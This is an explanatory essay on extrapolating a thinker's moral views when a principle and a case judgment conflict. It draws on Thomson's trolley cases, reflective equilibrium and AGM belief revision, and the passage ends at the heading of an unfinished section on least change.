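# Extrapolating a Thinker's View: Which Commitments to Hold Fixed

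## Principles, judgments and reflective equilibrium

Extrapolating a thinker's view means working out what they would accept, after reflection, on questions they never settled. People do this when they study a dead philosopher or wonder what a former teacher would have thought of a new problem. It is easy when everything the thinker accepted supports the same answer, but harder when one of their general principles conflicts with their judgment about a particular case. We then have to revise or reject one of the two, and the answer often depends on which one we choose.

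The debate about runaway trolleys supplies a compact example. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, wrote about these cases over more than two decades. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, listed what Thomson accepted in her 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley", and Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, picked out four sentences from that list. In substance they are:

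- (s1) A judge must not send an innocent person to her death on a false charge, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- (s2) A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
- (s3) A bystander on a bridge must not shove a man into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
- (s4) One must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

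The three verdicts on cases are consistent with one another, but adding s4 makes the set inconsistent. The judge can save the hostages only by having someone killed, so s4 implies that he must not do it, which is s1. The bystander on the bridge can save the workmen only by killing the man beside him, so s4 also implies s3. It counts in favor of s4 that a single rule explains two firm verdicts. But the bystander at the switch also has to choose between letting five die and killing one, the workman on the side track. So s4 implies that he must not throw the switch, which contradicts s2, the claim that he may.

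A thinker drawn to all four sentences therefore has to give something up. She can drop s4 and keep s1 and s3, but then she loses the reason that connected them. Or she can drop s2, which is hard because turning the trolley seems plainly permissible to most people, as it did to Thomson for a long time. Thomson gave up the principle (s4) in 1985 and the judgment (s2) in 2008.

A less obvious option is to keep all four sentences and reject a further premise needed to get from s4 to the denial of s2. This premise, which Rechnitzer files under background information, is that turning the trolley counts as killing the workman while standing by counts as letting the five die. Someone who rejected it would still be giving up a belief, but one about how to describe the case. Manuel Cordes, whose argument Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise in *Reflective equilibrium*, makes a similar point about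 matters of fact. He argues that a principle yields a verdict on a case only together with beliefs about that case. His example is the British rule against double jeopardy, which barred courts from re-examining a case. After DNA testing changed what people believed courts could find out, the rule clashed with their convictions, and they gave it up.

### Commitments and considered judgments

A commitment is anything the thinker accepts on the subject, whether general or particular. A particular judgment, such as s1, s2 or s3, is a verdict on one case or one narrow type of case. A principle, such as s4, is a claim that covers many cases and is meant to systematise other commitments.

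Rechnitzer, following Georg Brun, distinguishes principles from commitments by their function, not by how general they are. Commitments are what a thinker accepts, and principles belong to a system meant to account for those commitments. The same sentence can be both. For example, Thomson held from the start that negative duties (not to interfere with people) outweigh positive duties (to help them), and Rechnitzer lists this claim initially as one of Thomson's commitments and later as one of her principles.

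The difference between a commitment and a candidate theory matters to an extrapolator, the person or system that works out the extrapolation, because it affects what the thinker loses if a statement is rejected. In Freivogel's set-up, the starting commitments are s1, s2 and s3, and s4 is only a candidate theory. If s4 fails, the thinker loses a neat explanation but keeps all her beliefs. She would have to give up a conviction, however, if she had been asserting s4 for years. A general statement in someone's writings could be a commitment or a candidate theory, and the wording alone may not show which.

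Commitments also differ from intuitions. On Rechnitzer's account, a person can follow Thomson's 2008 argument and accept that the bystander must not turn the trolley, yet still feel that he may. The feeling lends some credibility to s2, the judgment that he may turn it, but the person no longer accepts s2.

Some commitments are also better evidence than others of what someone thinks. John Rawls, the political philosopher most closely associated with the method described below, wanted to start from considered judgments, the ones people make when little is distorting their moral capacities. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) sets seven tests for them. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain by it. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked carefully into the facts and heard the parties.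 The judge must feel certain of the judgment, and other competent judges must reach the same one on similar cases. Finally, the judgment must not come from consciously applying ethical principles, because a verdict reached by applying a principle is not an independent test of that principle.

The trolley judgments fail this test because it requires an actual conflict, which excludes all hypothetical cases. Rawls's later conditions are looser. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked, roughly, that the person have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly, and he allowed the inquirer to discard judgments made with hesitation. In a 1974 lecture, he added that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from verdicts on single situations to first principles.

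That addition matters a good deal for the conflict between s4 and s2. In 1951 Rawls was looking for what he called an explication, a set of principles that would reproduce competent people's considered judgments case by case. The only way to show that an explication was unsatisfactory was to find a considered judgment that it failed to yield or that it contradicted. If s2 had qualified as a considered judgment, s4 would have failed as an explication. Once general claims can count as considered judgments too, s4 may carry weight of its own, and the conflict is no longer automatically settled in favor of s2.

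Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects to the allowance for discarding hesitant judgments. He imagines two principles, P and Q, that give opposite verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone agrees with P on nine of them, each with little confidence, and with Q on the tenth, with complete confidence. If the hesitant judgments are discarded, the only one left supports Q, although P fits nine of the original ten. Knight grants that the person might prefer Q in the end, but he objects that discarding the hesitant judgments settles the matter before any weighing begins. An extrapolator who discards a thinker's tentative remarks at the start risks doing the same, perhaps without noticing.

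### Adjusting each to the other

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, proposed the method of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s as an account of how inferences are justified, and Rawls later named it. Goodman thought it was hopeless to try to prove induction sound from outside, and that rules of inference and accepted inferences had to justify one another. People amend a rule when it would license an inference they cannot accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Applied to the trolley, the method means keeping whichever of s2 and s4 one cannot bear to drop, and dropping the other. This fairly describes what people do, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure which of the two she could bear to lose, and it is even less help to someone deciding on her behalf.

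Rawls took the idea into ethics. A person starts from considered judgments, looks for principles that account for them, finds mismatches, and revises both judgments and principles until they agree. "Reflective equilibrium" refers to both this procedure and the state it ends in. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, warns against reading a single notion into everything Rawls wrote on the subject. The 1951 paper doesn't use the term and treats the problem differently, and even the two accounts in *A Theory of Justice* differ. In section 4, reflective equilibrium is a hypothetical state reached while trying to justify the "original position", Rawls's imagined contract in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium is implicit in section 9, and Rawls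 made it explicit in the 1974 lecture.

In the narrow form, we fit principles to the judgments a person already has and change those judgments only to smooth out irregularities. A narrow treatment of the trolley sentences would probably keep s1, s2 and s3 and look for an exception to s4 that lets the bystander throw the switch. In the wide form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, the person considers every principle to which her judgments might plausibly conform, along with the arguments for and against each, and draws on background theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Her judgments may change radically in the process. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this exercise, and he settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

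Widening the inquiry also increases the number of commitments a thinker may have to give up. Peter Singer has argued that people recoil from the footbridge case because shoving someone to his death resembles the violence of our evolutionary past, whereas nobody could kill with a railway switch until recently. Experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001 found more activity in brain areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer concludes that the difference between the two ways of killing has no moral weight. A thinker who found this convincing might give up s3, even though it never conflicted with anything, and s4 would then lose one of the two verdicts that supported it. She could end up permitting both the switch and the shove, a position that narrow equilibrium would probably not have led her to.

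Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium after Rawls, required that background theories rest on judgments other than those that already support the principle in question. Suppose an extrapolator defends s4 by citing the thinker's theory that negative duties outweigh positive ones. If the thinker's only ground for that theory was her reaction to the judge and footbridge cases, the extrapolator has counted s1 and s3 twice, and the theory adds no support for s4.

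Rawls did expect some judgments to be very hard to shift, such as the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called these "provisional fixed points", and we have strong reason to doubt an account of justice that conflicts with one. They are provisional because, in explaining the method, Rawls allowed that a person's whole sense of justice might change. A provisional fixed point is thus a commitment we test principles against for now but may later give up. Someone might treat s2 as a fixed point for twenty years and then abandon it. The idea doesn't identify which of a given person's commitments have this status.

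### Reporting, predicting and extrapolating

Only some uses of another person's view require settling a conflict like this one. Suppose we apply the view to a case that the thinker never discussed. Floodwater is heading for a house with five people in it, and an engineer can open a sluice that diverts the water to a house with one. If we keep s2 and give up s4, her verdict on the most similar case she discussed suggests that he may open the sluice, but if we keep s4, he must not.

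Someone who reports a thinker's view can decline to answer. The report contains what she wrote, said and did, with dates. It records that she permitted the bystander to turn the trolley, that she asserted s4, and that she said nothing about floods. If her judgment about the trolley contradicts s4, a faithful report includes the contradiction.

Predicting what she would say goes beyond what she has said, but it does not resolve the conflict. A forecaster might put the chance that she approves of opening the sluice at 80 per cent if someone asks her without preamble, and at 50 per cent if the footbridge has just come up. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the influence, so a good forecast allows for such effects. A forecaster may also be correct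 to predict that she will affirm s2 on Monday and s4 on Tuesday. Those two forecasts are consistent, even though s2 and s4 contradict each other.

To extrapolate her view is to claim what she would accept after reflection, and the Monday-and-Tuesday answer is not available here. A position that contains s4, s2 and the premise that turning the trolley is killing is not in equilibrium, so we must drop at least one of the three before we can attribute a position to her. Suspending judgment would mean giving up s2, since she would no longer say either that the bystander may turn the trolley or that he must not. Perhaps she would decide on reflection that ethics has no use for general principles, as some philosophers hold, but then she would have given up s4 along with all her other principles.

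This makes the distinction from prediction sound sharper than it is. In 1951 Rawls said that an explication is not a theory of what causes people's judgments, and he distinguished it from a psychological study of them. By 1974 he was describing the search for reflective equilibrium as a kind of psychology, and Mikhail argues that Daniels's influential version departs from Rawls by leaving the psychology out. A claim about what a person would accept after reflection is still a conjecture about that person. It differs from an ordinary prediction because the condition "after reflection" excludes the effects of question order and requires the answers to fit together.

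The remaining question is who or what decides which commitment yields. People who reflect for themselves make that decision, and Knight insists that it can only be theirs. He also reports Michael DePaul's distinction between two versions of the method. In the conservative version, a person revises judgments only to remove incoherence, and her initial degrees of commitment determine which ones she revises, so once somebody has written those degrees down, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, which DePaul and Knight both prefer, reflection may overturn even her firmest starting points, and an experience such as watching a film can legitimately change her mind. An extrapolator using the conservative version needs to know how firmly the thinker held s2 and s4, but few writers rank their commitments. Using the radical version means guessing at a change of mind that the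 thinker never had.

There may also be more than one answer to find. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of shared equilibria. Disagreement between people need not worry an extrapolator, who is concerned with only one thinker. A more awkward possibility, which Rawls conceded in 1971 and then set aside, is that even a single person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection may affect where it stops. If so, the same thinker, starting from the same four sentences, might keep the principle on one path and the bystander's permission on another, and be equally justified in both cases.

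## What it means to hold a commitment fixed

To follow any of these paths, an extrapolator has to leave some commitments alone while adjusting others. Holding a commitment fixed can mean at least four things: fixing it as evidence, provisionally, during the process, or in the result.

### Four senses of "fixed"

We fix a commitment as evidence when we treat it as settled that the thinker held it. In 1985 Thomson accepted s2, that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley, and no argument about trolleys can change that. Only a discovery about the record could, such as finding that we had misread a passage. Because we are fixing only what Thomson held at a given time, we can fix s2 as evidence alongside s4, the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one. We can also fix her later rejection of s2.

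A commitment is provisionally fixed when a theory has to fit it for now. Rawls's provisional fixed points have this status. If s2 has it, anyone who defends a principle that forbids turning the trolley must give a reason for overriding s2. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that initially tenable commitments have a presumption in their favor, so we may abandon them only if we have a reason. The verdicts on the judge (s1) and the footbridge (s3) plausibly have this status too. If s4 also has it, the presumption favors both sides of the conflict, so calling one side a fixed point does not resolve it.

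We hold some things fixed during the process because we use them to make the adjustments. They include background theories, the inferences between sentences, and the standards by which we assess a position. For example, we may be less sure that turning the trolley counts as killing the workman than we are of s2, but we keep that premise because without it we would see no conflict, and we can question it later. We also hold the standards fixed only provisionally. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium hold that we should decide what counts as justification, or even as consistency, during reflection, in light of all the relevant theory. An extrapolator who agrees with them still needs some standard of consistency to begin with.

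Finally, a commitment is fixed in the result when every acceptable endpoint (a position at which the adjusting stops) contains it, whatever else changes. This is a much stronger claim than the others. s2 doesn't qualify, because one way of resolving the conflict is to drop it. s1 and s3 do better, since we can resolve the conflict without changing either. But Singer's argument that our recoil from the shove has no moral weight gives a separate reason to doubt s3, so s3 is fixed only if we leave that argument out. Anyone who claims that a commitment is fixed in the result should therefore say which changes they considered.

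### Sliding from the record to the result

An extrapolator can easily slip from the claim about evidence to the claim about the result. Suppose that in 1990 he wants to know what Thomson would think about the engineer who can open a sluice and flood one house instead of five people's. He knows that she permitted the bystander to turn the trolley, and he reasonably tests candidate principles against that judgment. But to keep the search manageable, he discards every principle that contradicts that judgment, without considering what supports the principle. All the remaining principles permit the bystander to turn the trolley, so he reports that Thomson, on reflection, would permit it too. His filter guaranteed that conclusion however long he searched, so the search didn't show that it was true.

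Thomson gave up s2 in 2008. That doesn't prove the extrapolation wrong, since it was a claim about what she would accept after reflection, and she may have reflected badly in 2008. But it does show that holding s2 for many years didn't guarantee that she would keep it. An extrapolator could have made the same mistake earlier with s4. Using s4 as his filter just before 1985, he would have reported that Thomson, on reflection, must forbid the turn, when she was about to give up s4. Both extrapolators could quote her accurately, and their apparent disagreement about Thomson would come from their different filters.

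The record of a thinker's commitments still matters, even though any one of them might be given up. An endpoint without s2 must still be one that someone who once held s2 could have reached by reflection, and some formal models measure how far a position has moved from its starting point. An extrapolator who drops s2 and also forgets that Thomson ever held it has little left to distinguish her view from his own.

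### Three minimal repairs

The conflict involves only part of Thomson's position. If we set s1 and s3 aside, the smallest inconsistent set consists of s2, s4, and the claim that if s4 is true, the bystander must not turn the trolley. That claim combines the premise that turning the trolley is killing with the inference from s4 to that verdict.

Any two of the three are consistent. If we remove s2, the other two simply imply that the bystander must not turn the trolley. If we remove s4, the link is a conditional with a false "if" clause, and s2 stands. If we remove the link, s4 no longer reaches the case. There are therefore three minimal repairs, each of which removes one sentence and no more:

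- Drop the judgment, as Thomson did in 2008.
- Drop the principle, as she did in 1985.
- Deny that the principle covers the case, on the ground that turning the trolley isn't killing in the sense that s4 forbids.

*Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors 1992) opens with a similar conflict. A database contains the information that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Accepting this means removing at least one of the four entries, and logic doesn't determine which.

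He then points out that someone who retracts the generalisation about swans must also decide which of its weaker consequences to keep, such as the claim that all European swans except this one are white. Similarly, Thomson could drop s4 in several ways. She could keep the principle with an exception for railway switches, keep it with an exception for anyone who diverts an existing threat, or keep nothing like it. These positions agree about the trolley but differ about the flood. If she makes an exception only for railway switches, the engineer still must not open the sluice. If she makes one for diverting threats, the principle no longer forbids it. If she keeps no such principle, an extrapolator has to look elsewhere for an answer about the engineer. The extrapolation that she would give up the principle is therefore incomplete until we know what she would replace it with.

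### The theory of belief revision

Logicians and computer scientists have studied such repairs in general since the 1980s. The dominant theory is the AGM model, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, and it goes back to their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes, where norms also conflict.

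The model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and describes how to remove an unwanted one. We first find the maximal subsets that do not imply the unwanted sentence, meaning that adding back any omitted sentence would make the subset imply it. A selection function then picks the best of these subsets, and the person keeps the sentences that all the selected subsets share.

In the trolley case the unwanted sentence is a contradiction, and the starting set contains s1, s2, s3, s4 and the link. It has three maximal consistent subsets, one for each minimal repair:

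| Sentence removed | What remains |
|---|---|
| s2 | s1, s3, s4, the link |
| s4 | s1, s2, s3, the link |
| The link | s1, s2, s3, s4 |

If the selection function picks one subset, the thinker keeps that subset. If it picks the first two because they tie, the thinker keeps only what they share, which is s1, s3 and the link, and suspends judgment on both the bystander and the principle. If it picks all three, only s1 and s3 remain, and these commitments are fixed as long as we consider only minimal repairs.

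In AGM, the set usually also contains everything that follows logically from its members. Gärdenfors reports that this causes trouble at two extremes when a person has to accept a sentence that contradicts what she believes. If the selection function always picks a single subset, she ends up with an opinion on every sentence in the language. If it always picks all the subsets, she keeps only the new sentence and what follows from it. When extrapolating a thinker's views, the first policy would credit her with settled views on questions she never considered, and the second would discard nearly everything she thought.

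The assumption is even less suitable for someone whose commitments already conflict. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent people would have the same beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision describes an alternative, the belief base, which lists only the beliefs a person holds independently. Different people can then be inconsistent in different ways, and we can make each base consistent by removing its more dispensable beliefs.

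To use a belief base, however, the extrapolator must also know which beliefs the thinker holds independently. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree about everything until they learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Similarly, two thinkers may both assert s3 and s4, but one condemns the shove because it strikes her as wrong in itself, and the other only because s4 forbids it. If both give up s4, the first still condemns the shove and the second no longer has a view about it.

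### Where the ordering comes from

A selection function needs some basis for preferring one subset to another. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ordering beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctant the person is to give up one belief compared with another. When the person has to give up a belief, they give up the least entrenched one.

They set five conditions on the ordering. One of them, dominance, requires that if p entails q, then p is at most as entrenched as q, because anyone who gives up q must also give up p, but can sometimes give up p and keep q. Another condition ensures that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part.

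Together these conditions limit how entrenched a principle can be. The claim that shoving the man is killing him, combined with s4, entails s3. The combination therefore cannot be more entrenched than s3, so at least one of its two parts cannot be either. If Thomson was surer that the shove is a killing than she was of s3, then s4 was at most as entrenched as s3. In general, a principle cannot be more entrenched than a verdict it yields if the thinker holds the other premises more firmly than that verdict.

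But the conditions don't rank s4 against s2. Neither entails the other, so either one may be more entrenched, or they may be equally entrenched. Logic determines the three repairs and a few constraints on the ordering, but the rest of the ordering has to come from somewhere else. Gärdenfors thought it would be a mistake to expect logical properties alone to settle how people revise their beliefs.

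His own idea was to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power and informational value, so a law of nature would usually outrank a single fact. Applied to ethics, this rule would favor s4, which explains s1 and s3, over s2. It is doubtful that the rule carries over, because people who dispute s4 often think one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general moral claim, and they would say that a standing preference for general claims begs the question against them. Other rules rely on the thinker's confidence, for example, or on when she wrote.

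Entrenchment also doesn't, by itself, explain why someone kept a commitment. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that we can derive the ordering from a person's choices about what to give up, just as we can derive the choices from the ordering. Without separate evidence, such as how hesitantly Thomson wrote about each commitment, saying that she kept s2 in 1985 because it was more entrenched than s4 only restates that she kept it. The ordering also applies only to one set of beliefs at one time. Even if s2 outranked s4 in 1985, it may not have in 2008, so even a very entrenched commitment isn't necessarily fixed in the result.

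The thinker may also have had no ranking of her commitments. The standard conditions on such a ranking imply that any two beliefs are comparable, but if she never noticed a conflict between two of her commitments, she may never have compared them. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped the comparability requirement in 1991, and in their version the same change of belief can have more than one admissible outcome.

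Some choices of model settle the conflict without any ranking of s2 against s4. In the AGM model, a person who revises her beliefs always accepts the new sentence. That makes sense for the swan, because somebody has looked at the bird, but nobody can check s2 by looking at the trolley. An extrapolator who starts with s4 and the link and then revises by s2 is certain to keep s2, and if he swaps s2 and s4, he is certain to keep s4. Other variants don't always accept the new sentence. Makinson's "screened revision" also protects a set of core beliefs, so the person accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with them. This formally fixes a commitment in the result by stipulation. An extrapolator who protects both s2 and the link has already decided to reject s4, and he should defend that decision openly.

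### Whether anything is beyond revision

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument against treating any belief as permanently safe from revision. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that experience tests our beliefs together, not one at a time. When experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change something, but we have a good deal of choice about what. "Any statement can be held true come what may," he wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. A person can keep a belief about what is in front of her by dismissing contrary experience as a hallucination. By the same token, no statement is immune to revision. We might even give up a law of logic, and Quine noted that people had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics.

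Each repair of the trolley conflict illustrates this latitude. We can keep s2 by giving up s4 or the link, or keep s4 by giving up s2 and explaining away the feeling behind it, much as Singer explains away our recoil from the shove. Quine also allowed us to revise statements about how other statements are logically connected, so we could instead keep s2, s4 and the link and change the logic so that they no longer clash. The AGM model excludes this repair because it holds the logic fixed. Hardly anyone would change logic to resolve a trolley case, but the option shows that the earlier list of three repairs depends on our choice to hold the logic fixed.

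Quine thought some revisions were better than others. He expected people to be guided by conservatism, the tendency to disturb the whole system as little as possible, and by the search for simplicity. These may conflict in the trolley case. Dropping s2 leaves a simpler position, but a thinker who has built several other arguments on s2 may disturb less by dropping s4.

A natural objection is that some commitments partly define the subject under discussion. If someone said that a person can be killed without dying, we would suspect that she meant something else by "killed", not that she had a surprising view about killing. Similarly, someone who thinks the bystander both may and must not turn the trolley seems not to have grasped what "may" means. On this view, giving up such a commitment changes the subject. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew a related distinction between choosing a language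 and making factual claims within it. Quine replied that the difference is only one of degree, and that we choose a language on the same pragmatic grounds as a scientific hypothesis.

An extrapolator can leave that dispute open and still use the objection, because it bears on the third repair. Suppose we rescue s4 by declaring that driving a vehicle at a person never counts as killing him. Then a surgeon who ran a man over to get organs for five patients would not be killing him either. Anyone who asserted s4 almost certainly meant to condemn what the surgeon did, so this repair would keep the wording of s4 but lose the thinker's commitment.

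A more modest version of the repair is that diverting a trolley that already threatens five people isn't killing in the relevant sense. This fits s3, since the man who shoves his neighbor off the bridge diverts nothing onto him. It also leaves the surgeon guilty. But to attribute it to Thomson, we would need evidence that she used "kill" this way, or would have come to on reflection. Her wanting to keep both s2 and s4 isn't enough evidence for that.

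## Rules for deciding which commitment yields

Without such evidence, the link between s4 and the trolley stands, and the extrapolator has to choose between the principle (s4) and the judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley (s2). Philosophers have defended or practised at least six rules for making this kind of choice:

1. Principles first: keep the principle and give up the judgment about the case.
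2. Cases first: keep the judgment about the case and give up the principle.
3. Firmness: keep whichever commitment the thinker held more firmly, whatever its generality.
4. Least change: make the revision that disturbs the thinker's position least.
5. Origins: give up whichever commitment came from an unreliable source.
6. The thinker's habits: revise as the thinker did when her commitments conflicted before.

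Most defenders of these rules were asking what they themselves should believe about morality, not what somebody else would believe. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston 2010) reports a related distinction drawn by T. M. Scanlon. Reflective equilibrium can be interpreted descriptively, as a way of characterising the moral view that a person or group holds, or deliberatively, as a way of working out what to believe. Extrapolation falls somewhere between the two, since it describes a person deliberating. An argument that some rule leads to moral truth therefore helps an extrapolator only if the thinker would have found it convincing.

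### Principles first

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, is the usual example of a philosopher who puts principles first. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) lists him among those who treat general principles as the foundation of moral knowledge and trust intuitions about principles more than intuitions about cases. This classification is open to dispute, because Rawls thought Sidgwick had used something like reflective equilibrium, though Peter Singer argued against that reading in a 1974 paper.

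In the same paper, which McMahan quotes, Singer proposed that we assume our particular moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that groups once needed to survive. On that assumption, he wrote, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments."

*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) develops the argument by contrasting ethics with science. A scientific theory is meant to explain observations, so scientists can't discard an observation without explaining what went wrong. A moral theory is meant to answer the question of what we ought to do, not to explain why we make the judgments we do, and Singer thinks it could reject all our ordinary judgments and still be better than a theory that matched them.

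This contrast counts against an extrapolator borrowing the rule. He wants to know what Thomson would think, and her judgments are observations about her. If he discards s2, then like the scientist he needs some explanation of why she held it and why reflection would have removed it.

Read literally, the rule keeps s4 and drops s2. Singer instead keeps s2 and rejects both s3 (the ban on shoving the man) and s4. He holds that we should turn the trolley and also push the man off the footbridge, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He also praises an article by James Rachels against the common intuition that killing is worse than letting die, which is a very general moral claim. Singer protects commitments that have a rational basis, and he doesn't assume that every general claim has one. An extrapolator who puts principles first therefore has to say which principle. If Thomson also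 accepted some general claim about saving the greater number, s4 competes with another general principle.

He also needs evidence that she meant s4 to have no exceptions. DeGrazia and Millum note in *Methodology*, a chapter on bioethical reasoning, that many people doubt a commandment such as "Thou shalt not steal" because it allows no exceptions. People who call stealing wrong are often stating a rough generalisation, and Thomson may have meant s4 the same way. Even if cases never count against a principle, working through them can help by showing what the principle commits us to. Someone who sees that s4 forbids turning the trolley may realise that she never meant anything so strict.

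R. M. Hare's treatment of abortion shows how badly we can go wrong by putting principles first. Hare argued from the principle that we should do to others what we are glad that others did to us. Most of us are glad that nobody aborted us, so the principle counts against abortion. But by Hare's own account it also implies that remaining childless is generally wrong. McMahan observes that readers who notice this ask, as a separate question, how much it matters that a child would have been glad to exist, rather than going back to Hare's earlier books to check his arguments for the underlying theory. A thinker might have once endorsed Hare's principle but always believed that people may choose to have no children. If we put principles first, we would report that on reflection she thinks remaining childless is generally wrong, based on one sentence whose consequences she may never have worked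 out.

### Cases first

The opposite rule rests on how convincing some case judgments are. McMahan grants that physics has overturned many things that seemed obvious, but physical theories earned that authority through explanation, prediction and control. Philosophers don't even agree on what would justify a moral theory, so he thinks we can be fairly confident that no existing theory is well enough supported to make us give up a compelling judgment. W. D. Ross, whom Eggleston quotes, went further and thought that asking people to give up what they actually apprehend as right because a theory requires it was as absurd as asking them to disown an experience of beauty.

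Frances Kamm, a philosopher known for testing principles against long series of invented cases, has turned this attitude into a procedure. In instructions that Norcross quotes in *Off Her Trolley?*, she says we should consider as many of our own case judgments as we need, and not dismiss any as errors just because they conflict with a simple principle that accounts for some of the others. We should assume instead that a different principle can account for them all. In the trolley problem, this means keeping s2 and looking for a principle that yields all three verdicts. Voorhoeve, who interviewed Kamm about her method, likewise concludes that something other than the difference between killing and letting die must explain why we judge the bridge and the side track differently.

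A principle that separates the two cases is hard to find. Singer describes one popular candidate, that shoving the man uses him as a means to saving the others, whereas turning the trolley doesn't use the workman. But in another version, the side track loops back toward the five, and only hitting a very large man lying on the loop will stop the trolley from reaching them. Turning the trolley then uses him as a means, and most people still approve of it. Anyone who shares their verdict and puts verdicts about cases ahead of principles has to drop this principle too.

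McMahan supports this rule less clearly than his way of working suggests. He begins with cases, but he holds that principles, once found, are more basic and more secure than the verdicts that led us to them. He writes that "the order of discovery is the reverse of the order of justification." On his view, case judgments are evidence of deeper values, and some of that evidence is misleading. A principle supported by a wide range of cases could therefore overrule s2, but s4 hardly has that support, with two verdicts in its favor and one against.

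To apply the rule, we need the thinker's own verdicts. Kamm tells people to consult their own judgments and not a survey of everyone's, so we can't fill a gap in Thomson's record with the majority view about the loop case. We also have to watch for a bias against precise writers. DeGrazia and Millum point out that a precise or wide-ranging theory is easier to refute, simply because we can see what it implies. A thinker who wrote s4 gives us something to test against s2, but one who wrote only that killing is a grave matter doesn't. If we always side with the case over the principle, we will reject the precise thinker's principles and keep the vague thinker's.

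Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, reports another complaint, that her distinctions are ad hoc and that she resembles the followers of Ptolemy, who kept adding spheres to save their astronomy. A historical example seems to me more damaging to the rule of putting cases first than any charge of complexity. McMahan recalls that most white people in the American South before the Civil War thought slavery was obviously justified. One of them might also have professed that all men are created equal. If we put his judgments about cases first, we conclude that, on reflection, he would defend slavery and give up his belief in equality.

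### Firmness

The examples of the slaveholder and Hare's reader suggest that generality shouldn't decide which commitment yields. DeGrazia and Millum sometimes keep the judgment about a case and sometimes keep the principle, depending largely on how confident they are in each. One of their examples is the principle that people act involuntarily if something external causes them to act. Suppose someone agrees to tutor a student for a reasonable fee. The prospect of money caused her to agree, but she surely agreed voluntarily. They expect most people to drop the principle, because the judgment that she agreed voluntarily is secure, similar counterexamples are easy to find, and the principle looks oversimplified. When they discuss animals, however, they keep the principle that the well-being of all sentient creatures matters a great deal, and they reject common judgments about how we may treat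 animals.

Rawls allowed us to discard hesitant judgments, a rule philosophers call the confidence constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also required confidence in any later revisions. The firmness rule compares two commitments once they conflict, whereas the confidence constraint may remove one of them before anyone notices a conflict. DeGrazia and Millum accept a version of the constraint because they think a theory is most useful where we are unsure, so it should guide our hesitant judgments. They grant that confidence comes in degrees and that sorting judgments into accepted and rejected is a simplification.

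Knight reports that Scanlon sees nothing wrong with also trying to account for hesitant judgments, but accepts that confident ones may be a good starting point. Joseph Raz and Knight both object that although a judgment held with low confidence is likely to be rejected during reflection, this is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. The encyclopedia illustrates the worry with someone who has firm far-right commitments but also feels some pull toward equality and liberty, without much confidence or a clear idea of what they involve. Discarding hesitant judgments would remove ones that reflection might have strengthened.

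An extrapolator also has reason to keep a thinker's hesitations, since they may show where she is about to change her mind. If Thomson had expressed doubt about s2 in a 1990s footnote, the constraint would have removed the best clue to what she did in 2008.

Without the constraint, we still have to decide how to combine degrees of firmness. Suppose a thinker rates her confidence in s2 at 9 out of 10 and in s4 at 7, and also has five hesitant verdicts, each rated 2, against diverting floods, gas clouds and other threats. If we compare only s2 and s4, s2 wins. If we add up the ratings of everything that a general permission to divert threats would contradict, the total is 17, against 9 for s2. The firmness rule doesn't specify whether to add the ratings, and it isn't obvious that such ratings can be added.

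The extrapolator has to infer firmness from how often the thinker repeated a claim, how she qualified it, what other claims she based on it, and whether she kept it when others criticized it. These signs are imperfect, because people write more cautiously in journals than in lectures. Thomson long thought it clear that the bystander may turn the trolley, so before 2008 the rule probably favors s2. But firmness doesn't help with the slaveholder, because he may have held his worst belief most firmly.

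### Least change

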